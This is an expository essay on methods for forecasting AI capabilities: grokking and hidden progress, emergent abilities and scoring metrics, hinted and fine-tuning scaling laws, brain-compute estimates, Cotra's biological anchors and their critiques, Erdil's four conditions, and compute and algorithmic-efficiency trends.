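| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

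For about 8,000 epochs the network was building the right method, but its test score didn't improve. The score jumped only in the cleanup phase, after the method was in place. Presumably the memorised material had been overriding the correct answers, since the restricted loss, which ignores that material, was already falling. Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay, a training setting that pushes weights towards zero. Rotation needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Their networks didn't grok without weight decay or a similar penalty, and with enough training data the delay disappeared.

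### Hidden progress on a search problem

Six months earlier, Barak, Edelman and colleagues had found a similar plateau and explained part of it mathematically in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). Their networks took strings of n bits as input. The correct output depended on whether the number of ones among k particular bits was odd or even, and the network had to learn which bits mattered. If three of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. A guess that includes only two of the correct bits does no better than chance, so the error rate doesn't show that it is close.

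Two results suggest that training doesn't find the right set by random search. A random search would sometimes succeed early by luck, but across a million trials Barak and colleagues saw no network succeed much sooner than was typical. Widening the network should also have helped a random search, because it amounts to running more searches at once, but beyond a certain point extra width stopped helping.

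Barak and colleagues' explanation is that each training step changes the weights of the relevant bits slightly differently from the weights of the other bits. For one simple starting point, this difference shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), where n is the length of the string and k is the number of relevant bits. With three relevant bits, doubling the length of the string halves the difference. The difference is small, but it accumulates. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which grew throughout the plateau. This measure also distinguished real learning from training on noise. They proved that an idealised network, trained on long strings with enough relevant bits, spends nearly all of its training time with an error rate of at least 49%, when guessing would give 50%.

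### When the score creates the jump

Large language models also seem to gain some abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the sudden rise often comes from scoring models with "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics", and that continuous metrics give smooth, predictable curves (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025).

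Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. If each token is independently right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

LeCun's argument about compounding errors uses the same formula, but applies it to longer answers rather than better models. Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% adds 11 points to the score, while the smaller improvement from 80% to 95% adds 49. On a test of 100 such questions, the first model would most likely score zero. The average number of correct tokens rises from 5 to 8 to 9.5 out of ten, without a jump.

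Real models follow this pattern at least some of the time. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) counted a task as solved only when every token in a run was correct, and the measured success rates followed the S-shaped curve expected from steady token-level improvement. Multiple-choice tests can also hide progress. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a model whose probability for the correct option rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every question. The model still scores zero if each question has a wrong option that remains slightly more probable.

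However, changing the score does not remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict the next token of ordinary text. On certain tasks, performance rose sharply only once this loss fell below a threshold, whether or not the score was continuous.

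*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested networks on addition and scored each answer by its worst token, a measure that changes smoothly whenever the token losses do. Networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets chance details such as the starting weights, still fell into separate clusters. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found something similar in Pythia, a family of openly released language models. On a simple repetition task, some of the small models succeeded and others of the same size never did, while all ten models succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers in the network). The ability also appeared at different points in training in different runs. This suggests that even a very good forecast of when a particular run will gain an ability has to allow for chance.

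Smooth scores don't directly measure what people usually care about, such as whether the program runs or the sum is right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also points out that researchers may find the smooth score only after seeing the jump. A smooth score doesn't necessarily track what the network has learned, either. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) shows that it can rise because the last stage, which turns the internal state into output, has improved while the internal state has not.

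Schaeffer and colleagues explained some of the jumps, but not all. Their argument is more useful as advice to forecasters, who should look for a more fine-grained score before concluding that a network isn't improving.

### Forecasting from models that still fail

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get information out of models that score at chance. Fine-tuning is a further round of training on examples of one task. After it, weaker models begin to succeed, and the more examples they get, the weaker a model can be and still succeed. Snell and colleagues described the score with

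score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss. The score stays at its floor B until the loss falls below E, the point of emergence. They let E depend on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Once both formulas have been fitted to fine-tuned models, setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt predicts where a model will start to succeed without fine-tuning.

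They fitted the law to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, all of which performed at or near chance, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 nats (their unit of loss) of the true point. They then withheld the stronger copies to see how early the forecast would have worked. It would have worked 4.3-fold ahead in training compute on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 3.9-fold ahead on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On the other two benchmarks, the figures were 2.3-fold and 1.9-fold.

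Fourfold is only two doublings, and Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had forecast scores 1,000-fold ahead on tasks where small models already did better than chance. Snell's team also made one real forecast, that models built like Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to solve the APPS programming problems at about 325 billion parameters. Nobody could check it, because the largest LLaMA 2 has 70 billion.

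The best result so far is from November 2026. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier instead of training the model for it. They show the model part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or they let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. Small models then score above zero, and accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help. In its simplest form, their law is

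accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, C is the logarithm of training compute and H is the amount of help. A given amount of help is therefore worth a fixed multiple of compute. Setting H to zero predicts the score on the original test.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on Delphi, a series of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Without hints, these models score near zero on GSM8K up to about 10²² FLOP. With half the words of a solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scores above 7%. Using only models up to 10²⁰ FLOP, they forecast the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points, although it was trained with 1,000 times as much compute. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same smaller models' scores without hints was 13 points too low. Over several model families and harder tests, the hints reduced the typical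 error from 21 points to 4.3.

These forecasts concern models that already existed, and van Adrichem and colleagues chose the shape of their formula after looking at how accuracy changed across whole families. The 1,000-fold result also relied on a stronger model that had access to the solution. The main comparison leaves out tests on which every model in a family scored zero, so it is weak evidence of how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. The method could still be tried when models score near zero on a benchmark, as they did on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. A tester could have told the models some of each game's rules and measured how much each model needed to be told.

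### Measures found in hindsight

Neither of these methods uses measurements from inside the network. The internal measures have a more basic problem, because researchers designed them after they had understood the trained network. Nanda and colleagues could compute the restricted loss at epoch 2,000 only because they knew which five frequencies the network would be using at the end. They acknowledge that their analysis took a great deal of manual work, covers one task in a tiny network, and gives no way to predict when the jump will come.

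Barak and colleagues needed less hindsight because they used theory to choose what to measure, but few tasks are simple enough for such a theory. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that require no analysis of the particular task but are harder to interpret.

In their November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude that nearly all evidence of early warning from inside networks is still retrospective. They add that nobody has shown that the numerical results on grokking carry over to large language model training, which differs in the amount of data, weight decay and number of passes over the data.

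*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) gives a partial answer for induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. For example, after "A B C A B", the model predicts C. Earlier research had shown that a simpler component, which makes each position attend to the token just before it, forms first. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language and used this component as an early sign of induction. It appeared a median of 975 steps before induction did, about 15% of the run. A signal based on the training loss ranked the runs just as well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so it was detecting the jump as it happened.

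Howe then finalized the rule and published it before running new tests. The rule was that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. This held for all ten wider networks and for nine of ten networks trained on a different language. Howe also trained networks that could never learn induction, because their training text contained no repetition or they had only one layer, and the alarm did not go off for any of them.

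The rule failed in a language where attending to the previous token was useful for its own sake. There, the alarm went off in all ten networks that couldn't learn induction. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of induction itself, removed these false alarms. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, more than doubled the wait between the alarm and induction. Howe replaced the fixed wait with a proportional one, in which the alarm comes about 84% of the way to induction, and this passed a further test on five new networks. The study is one person's preprint about very small models, and no one else has repeated it yet, but it includes forecasts made before the results, which the earlier work lacked.

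The evidence is thinner in larger models. Howe examined public copies of Pythia and of OLMo, another open family, from different stages of training. The early component came before induction in every case. However, all the Pythia models acquired induction at the same point, so they can't show whether the early component predicts which runs will acquire it sooner. Barez and colleagues describe two similar sequences. In one, attention to grammatical structure forms before a model does well on grammar tests. In the other, circuits for recalling facts form while factual accuracy is still flat. Suppressing the grammatical attention delays the improvement in grammar, so the early structure seems to be a cause, at least in that case.

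*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) includes the largest models of these studies, with sizes ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models gained skills in much the same order, even across families trained on different data. Tasks with similar internal representations also had similar learning curves, which made it possible to predict the curve for a composite task without testing the model on it.

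That is forecasting from a network's internals, in models large enough to be useful, but for skills that other models were already known to have. Every method here requires someone to name the ability first. Howe's alarm needs a known precursor, fine-tuning needs examples of the task, and hints need either a worked solution or a model that can already do the task. Tasks that no AI can yet attempt, which matter most in Erdil's argument, will often have none of these.

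## Estimating the distance from the human brain

If people can do a task that no AI can yet attempt, the human brain is a working example to study. Forecasters can estimate the resources a brain uses, compare them with what machines have, and extrapolate to the date when machines catch up.

Suppose the brain performs R operations per second, a computer at some chosen price performs C, and C doubles every T years. The computer catches up after

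years = T × log₂(R / C)

The predicted time to the crossing depends on the logarithm of R, so even large errors in R change it fairly little. With a doubling time of two years, overestimating the brain by a factor of 100 makes the predicted crossing only about 13 years too late.

### From the retina to the whole brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

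10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives an estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. That is only 1,000 per neuron, which Moravec says is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He was estimating the computing power efficient programs would need to do what large groups of neurons do.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer with about a thirtieth of that power. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was a thirtieth as efficient at chess as a purpose-built machine. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, so the comparison only weakly supports his estimate.

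The estimate also depends on how one scales from the retina to the brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that he first estimated 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s, based on a comparison with switching in computer circuits. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

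His predicted dates changed more than this, mainly because he changed his mind about who would pay. In 1974 he thought an Apollo-scale effort could assemble the hardware in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he was waiting for the hardware to be available in a $10,000 computer, which he expected by about 2020 or 2030. In 1998 he was waiting for a computer that cost $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

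The time needed to match the human brain also depends on how quickly computing speed doubles. Moravec notes in *Rise of the Robots* that high-end desktop machines had reached about 10⁹ instructions per second by the end of the 1990s. They were 100,000 times too slow to match the brain, a gap of nearly 17 doublings. He reported doubling times of two years after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, closing the gap would take about 33, 25 or 17 years, respectively.

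Some of the crossings have already happened. In 2004, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over 10¹³ operations per second, which was Moravec's 1980s figure for the whole brain. This did not lead to human-level AI, and Moravec had not promised that it would. *Rise of the Robots* gives 2050 as the date when robots start to rival human intelligence, well after his date for cheap hardware. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, went further and held that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. A forecaster can use the crossing date to estimate when the hardware requirement will be met, but on McCarthy's view, hardware might not be what limits progress.

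### Counting synapses

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecast of this kind. As Erdil recounts, Kurzweil estimated in 1999 that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations per second. He multiplied the number of neurons by the connections per neuron and by how often a neuron fires. For example, 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, firing 200 times a second, give 2 × 10¹⁶. He then combined his estimate with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and predicted human-level AI in 2029.

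Tim Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, objects that a neuron does much more than pass signals on. It receives its inputs through branching fibres called dendrites, which can produce electrical spikes of their own and so do some processing before the neuron fires. Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, compares a single neuron to a whole convolutional network, the kind long used to recognise images. His estimate for the brain is

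8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 200 steps per second × (10,000 synapses × 5) × (250 branches × 5) ≈ 1.075 × 10²¹

The two fives are the five most recent time steps that Dettmers counts for each synapse (a connection between neurons) and for each branch. He calls the result a lower bound because it leaves out gene regulation, protein signalling, glial cells and learning. He concludes that a technological singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, is unlikely this century.

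His estimate of the brain is not enough to support that conclusion. He put the fastest computer of July 2013 at 0.58 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in practical use, about 21 doublings short of that estimate. At two years per doubling, computers would reach it around 2055. To rule that out for this century, he also has to show that chips will stop improving.

In *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, Steven Byrnes (2021) accepts the counts of neurons and time steps but rejects the rest of the formula. Dettmers multiplies synapses by branches, which assumes a calculation for every pairing of the two, although most synapses are nowhere near a given branch. A program could process each synapse and then combine the results branch by branch, which replaces the multiplication with an addition. It could also keep a running record of the neuron's state, so it wouldn't need the two factors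 of five. At any given moment, most synapses have been silent for hundreds of milliseconds, which reduces the computation needed by roughly another factor of ten.

With these changes, the work per neuron per step falls from 62.5 million operations to about 1,250 (1,000 active synapses plus 250 branches). This is a factor of 50,000, which matches Byrnes's own rough figure. He warns against dividing Dettmers's number by 50,000 and treating the result as an estimate for the brain, because he is arguing only that 10²¹ has no good support. For an actual estimate, he defers to a report by Joseph Carlsmith, whose several methods mostly give values between 10¹² and 10¹⁸.

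Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that a complicated mechanism can do a simple job, so the biology that Dettmers leaves out may not need to be simulated. In an example he added in 2025, a programmer struggled to run a perfectly faithful Super Nintendo emulator on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was about 1,000 times faster than the console. Emulators that were merely good enough to play ran on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Simulating a brain's cells could be similarly wasteful if the goal is only to reproduce what the brain can do.

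Dettmers had anticipated this reply and called it "rather arrogant", since nobody knows how the brain learns. He argues that evolution must have heavily optimised an organ that uses so much energy. He is probably right about energy, but a brain can be very energy-efficient without being efficient in its use of arithmetic operations, and evolution was limited to slow cells.

Byrnes himself estimated in 2023 that 10¹⁴ operations per second would be more than enough. He allowed one operation for each of the 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals that pass through the brain's synapses every second, and thought an efficient program would need far fewer. He gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC of that year could run a human-level AI, once someone knew how to write one. If he is right, Moravec's forecast of cheap hardware in the 2020s was about right too.

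| Estimate | Operations per second | Shift in the crossing date, compared with 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | 13 years earlier |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10¹³ | 7 years earlier |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | none |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁶ | 13 years later |
| Dettmers, 2015 | 10²¹ | 47 years later |
| Byrnes, 2023 | 10¹⁴ | none |
| Erdil, 2025 | 10¹⁵ | 7 years later |

The last column assumes that computing power doubles every two years. Excluding Dettmers's estimate, the estimates differ by a factor of 10,000 but span only 26 years.

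### Cotra's biological anchors

All these figures are for running a brain-like system. Training one takes far more computation, and in 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, tried to estimate how much. She wanted to predict when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that she estimated how much computation the brain does, then how much it would take to train a neural network that does the same amount, and adjusted for future improvements in algorithms.

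The second step has no single answer, so Cotra used several comparisons, which she called anchors. The smallest is the computation a brain performs in one human lifetime. The largest, at more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP, is the computation performed by all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Estimates for training a brain-sized network fall in between. They depend on how long the network must act before it finds out how well it did, because longer tasks require more computation for each lesson. The estimates for short, medium and long tasks are roughly 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶ FLOP.

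Each anchor becomes a spread of possible requirements, and each gets a weight. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by year t is then

P(t) = w₁ × P(F₁ ≤ C(t)) + w₂ × P(F₂ ≤ C(t)) + …

Here F₁ is the amount of compute needed if the first anchor is right, w₁ is the weight on that anchor, and so on. C(t) is the effective compute of the largest affordable training run, meaning its training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. (Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance.)

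A simplified example uses only the three brain-sized networks, weighted equally. In a year when C(t) reaches 10³³, it exceeds nearly all of the spread around 10³⁰, half of the spread around 10³³, and almost none of the spread around 10³⁶. The probability is therefore about (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 50%. Cotra's full version put the median in the early 2050s.

### Which of Cotra's numbers were wrong

Six years later, most people who make such forecasts expect human-level AI sooner than that. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces the difference mainly to one number. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Epoch AI's measurements with the growth rates in Cotra's model and in a later version by Tom Davidson.

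| Growth per year | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 follows from the other two forecasts, because effective compute is the product of the first two rows. Cotra forecast spending and the price of computing well but ignored that developers would train for longer. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall. The effect is large because it compounds: growing by ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion) takes 18 years at the forecast rate and less than ten at the measured one.

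Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part. Her main source was one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She used a slower rate because she thought researchers would find it easier to optimise for a narrow benchmark than for something nobody had yet built. Keeping the 1.7-fold rate would have raised the growth of effective compute only to about 4.8-fold a year. Alexander attributes the rest of the shortfall to efficiency improving much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the obvious gains.

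Davidson's version lets AI speed up AI research, and that change alone moved the forecast date from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put the measured rates into this version, the date moved to 2030. The corrected rates therefore account for 13 of the 23 years. Alexander remarks that 2030 matches current opinion, but this doesn't confirm the model, because current opinion could also be wrong.

Alexander defends the anchors by arguing that the extreme ones cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible, a brain-sized network that handles tasks of hours to days, would hardly change the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* compares this to an economist whose growth forecast allows for the Second Coming at one end and helpful aliens at the other. The two might cancel, but nobody would trust the numbers in between. The essay's actual example of an implausible anchor is the evolution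 anchor, because nematode worms account for over 90% of it and individual worms' nervous systems have little to do with how humans evolved.

Even when errors cancel, only the middle of the distribution stays accurate. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Alexander cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, who had pointed out in an earlier review that the model used single values for the price of computing and for algorithmic progress, though both were uncertain. The wide range of anchors made the forecast look cautious, even though the model gave no range for the growth rate that mattered most.

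### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about AI, rejected the whole approach, arguing that we can't use the resources biology needs to estimate what a different design would need. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive when computers could first draw 20 watts. The evolution anchor looks even worse on this view. As Alexander put it in a 2022 post, scientists working in laboratories and nematodes eating each other are such different ways of designing things that it makes no sense to estimate one from the other.

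Yudkowsky also expected new paradigms, and he thought a steady rate of improvement couldn't represent them. An inventor in 1900 couldn't have built an aeroplane with any amount of money, but one in 1920 could. From this he inferred that Cotra's dates were too late, because either existing methods would succeed early or researchers would have decades to find better ones.

Cotra's defenders could reply that the model already included algorithmic progress, with the compute needed for a task halving every two to three years. In Alexander's 2022 post, they add that the model wasn't very sensitive to this term, but the review of her growth rates suggests it was.

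A better reply treats the brain as an upper bound, as Byrnes does. At least one design works with the computing power the brain has, so Yudkowsky's objection can only make the date earlier. However, the bound applies only to the computing power needed to run the right algorithm, and finding that algorithm could still take any amount of time.

Alexander also argues that by 2026 no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had occurred, and that scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its compute, size or data, had mostly held. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* proposes test-time compute, which means letting a model reason at length before it answers, as a candidate for such a shift. It estimates that GPT-5 used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. A commenter there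 replies that test-time compute was a one-off gain worth about two years, because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. As with Hanson's restarts, nobody said in advance what would count as a paradigm shift.

Yudkowsky seems to have been right that Cotra's dates were too late and that the anchors had little justification. But he predicted only a direction, which is much easier to get right than a distribution of dates. The largest known error in Cotra's model was also in a growth rate, to which his argument about biology doesn't apply.

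### Erdil's four conditions

Erdil's version of the brain comparison treats the algorithm as a separate requirement. For any mental task that people can do, he says, the following should be enough to build a network that does it:

1. **Runtime compute** of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly what the brain performs.
2. **Training compute** of 10²⁴ FLOP, since a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30.
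3. **A learning algorithm** that takes up much less than 100 megabytes and much less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP to discover. The size limit comes from the genome, which has to contain the brain's own learning algorithm. The search limit comes from thermodynamics, which restricts how much useful computation evolution can have done.
4. **Data**, as much as a person takes in over a lifetime.

Erdil considers the first, second and fourth conditions met for most tasks. Frontier systems passed 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute around 2023. Since AI still fell short of people at many tasks in 2025, he infers that the algorithms were missing.

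The count depends on Erdil's figure for the brain. At Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP per second, thirty years of life would take 10³⁰ FLOP, a million times Erdil's threshold. The fourth condition is also debatable for physical skills, given LeCun's estimate of how much visual data young children take in.

To put a probability on the third condition, Erdil assumes that the compute needed to find the algorithm is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between what the field has spent so far and 10⁴⁵ FLOP. He puts spending so far at somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP and expects the total to grow about 1,000-fold by the end of the decade, which is three orders of magnitude. Starting from 10³⁰, the chance of success by then is

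3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

Starting from 10²⁶, it is 3/19, or about 16%. Erdil gives "around 20%" and halves it to 10% to allow for errors in the model.

The answer comes almost entirely from the assumed distribution, and other choices give very different results.

| Assumption about the compute needed | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Even across orders of magnitude, 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁵ | 20% |
| The same, but starting at 10²⁶ | 16% |
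| The same, but from 10³⁰ to 10³⁶ | 50% |
| Bell curve over orders of magnitude, centred between 10³⁷ and 10³⁸ | 6% |
| Even across FLOP, 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁵ | about one in a trillion |

The bell curve has a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The last row looks absurd because it treats every amount of FLOP as equally likely, and nearly all the numbers below 10⁴⁵ are close to 10⁴⁵. Spreading the probability over orders of magnitude is a sensible choice when the scale of a quantity is unknown. It is still a choice, because the only evidence so far is that the search has not yet succeeded, which removes the bottom of the range and leaves the rest as it was.

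Yudkowsky's objection to the evolution anchor applies to the top of the range too. Evolution tried variations blindly, while researchers use theory and small experiments, so 10⁴⁵ could be far too high. Erdil calls his own calculation conservative because he expects the first human-level systems to use worse algorithms than the brain's and make up for it with more compute, both in training and in use. Developers can also spread the cost of one training run over every copy of a model, which isn't possible with brains. He therefore thinks the true probability is significantly higher than 10% but doesn't say by how much.

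His assumption also makes the forecast depend on how fast compute grows. A thousandfold increase in just under six years is about half an order of magnitude a year, which adds a little over 3 percentage points to the chance each year. If compute only doubled every two years, the chance would rise by about 1 point a year.

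## Extrapolating compute and efficiency

A forecast that relies on growing compute, as Erdil's does, has to say how fast the inputs to AI are growing and how much improvement each increase buys. For the second of these, forecasters usually turn to a scaling law. The simplest form is

L = a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute and L is the loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token. Researchers find a and b by training models of different sizes and fitting a curve. With b = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a drop of about 11%. The next tenfold increase reduces the remaining loss by about 11% again.

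*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) reports exponents from about 0.05 to 0.15, depending on the task, model and data.

| Increase in compute | Loss remaining if b = 0.05 | Loss remaining if b = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 89% | 71% |
| 100-fold | 79% | 50% |
| 1,000-fold | 71% | 35% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 50% | 13% |

The law predicts average loss over all kinds of text, but not which abilities a model will have at a given loss. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compares pictures that different sizes of the image generator Parti made from the same prompt. The ability to spell words in the pictures appeared somewhere between 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. A smooth curve of average loss doesn't show when such an ability will appear, so predicting one requires a further step, such as the fine-tuning or hint methods.

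### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The exponent of 0.05 comes from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, N, times the number of training tokens, D, so a developer with more compute must decide how to divide it between a larger model and more text. Kaplan's team advised using most of the added compute to enlarge the model.

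In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this with a model called Chinchilla and a law with separate terms for size and data:

L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

E is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, because text itself is partly unpredictable. The fitted values of α and β are about 0.34 and 0.28. With those values, the loss for a compute budget C is lowest when N grows in proportion to C^0.45 and D in proportion to C^0.55, so model size and data should grow at nearly the same rate. The part of the loss above E then falls as C^(−0.15).

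*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work traced Kaplan's error to small models, a parameter count that left out the embeddings (the table of vectors for tokens), and a fixed-length warm-up at the start of training.

Both laws are outdated as descriptions of how developers train frontier models, because they cover only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Since 2024, developers have also spent heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, and on letting models reason at length before they answer. Loss on ordinary text doesn't measure what either of these adds.

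### Why steady gains take exponential inputs

Under a power law, each equal percentage reduction in loss multiplies the compute needed by the same factor, so a developer who wants the loss to fall by the same percentage each year must increase compute exponentially. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, inverts Kaplan's law to show that the compute needed rises as the 20th power of accuracy, defined as one divided by the loss. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 took about 4 × 10²¹, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so each visible improvement required around 70 times as much compute as the last.

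Theories of why this happens often attribute it to the data. A model learns common patterns early because they appear on every page. Rarer patterns may appear only once in a million pages, so the model has to read far more text to encounter each new batch of them.

Ord remarks that in computer science, a method that needs exponentially more resources for steady gains usually counts as brute force. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026) applies this to every kind of compute scaling. It also explains why developers were still right to be excited. Even a training run thousands of times larger than any before it was within reach of a big company, and a small drop in loss can be worth a great deal of money, so revenue may grow faster than the technical measures do.

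Compute isn't the only input, either. Douglas and Verstyuk model research output Y from computing capital K and the number of researchers R:

Y = A × K^0.2 × R^0.8

The exponent of 0.2 comes from the share of income that goes to capital in US research firms and was not fitted to AI data. Under Moore's law, computing doubles five times in ten years, a 32-fold increase. Since 32^0.2 = 2, the formula gives a doubling every ten years, which matches the doubling time of AI papers and patents. Benchmark measures have doubled in about three years. The formula explains this only if AI's share of all computing has been rising, as Nvidia's revenue suggests.

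### Multiplying compute by efficiency

If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute, the quantity in Cotra's model, grows by

5 × 3 = 15-fold a year

Suppose that compute then stops growing and efficiency doesn't.

| | Both grow | Only efficiency grows |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute per year | 15-fold | 3-fold |
| Doubling time | 3.1 months | 7.6 months |
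| Time to grow 1,000-fold | 2.6 years | 6.3 years |
| Fall in loss per year, if b = 0.05 | 13% | 5% |

Efficiency accounts for about 40% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, so if compute stopped growing, progress would continue but be about 60% slower. This assumes that efficiency would improve at the same rate without more compute, which is doubtful.

Forecasters were multiplying trends like this before the current boom. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, an essay from 2020, estimated that by 2030 algorithms would improve 100- to 1,000-fold, hardware would improve 8- to 13-fold, and training budgets would grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold. Together, these amount to an 800,000- to 130-million-fold increase in effective compute. At the 10.7-fold annual growth reported in the review of Cotra's model, effective compute would pass the lower figure in under six years and the upper one in about eight.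 The essay's range was therefore probably too low, although it seemed very high at the time.

Readers criticized the algorithmic part. One argued that once somebody has solved a task, it becomes easy to find faster ways to solve it, but that these speedups don't carry over to unsolved tasks. The essay's author later added a note saying they were less confident about algorithmic progress. The objection is good in principle, but Cotra made a similar adjustment to her efficiency rate, and her estimate ended up far too low.

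### Why estimates of efficiency run from 3 to 60

Researchers can estimate a model's FLOP from its size and data, but they have to infer its algorithmic efficiency by comparing it with other models. The most widely cited estimate comes from a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and others, who fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold in total, or roughly threefold a year.

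Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a broader measure. They first combined scores on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln C + q

where q is the quality of a model's algorithms. The estimate takes two steps:

1. Models in one family share a training recipe, so q is the same for all of them. Plotting capability against the logarithm of compute within a family gives k. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168.
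2. With k fixed, each frontier model's capability and compute give its q. This rose by 0.297 a year.

The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

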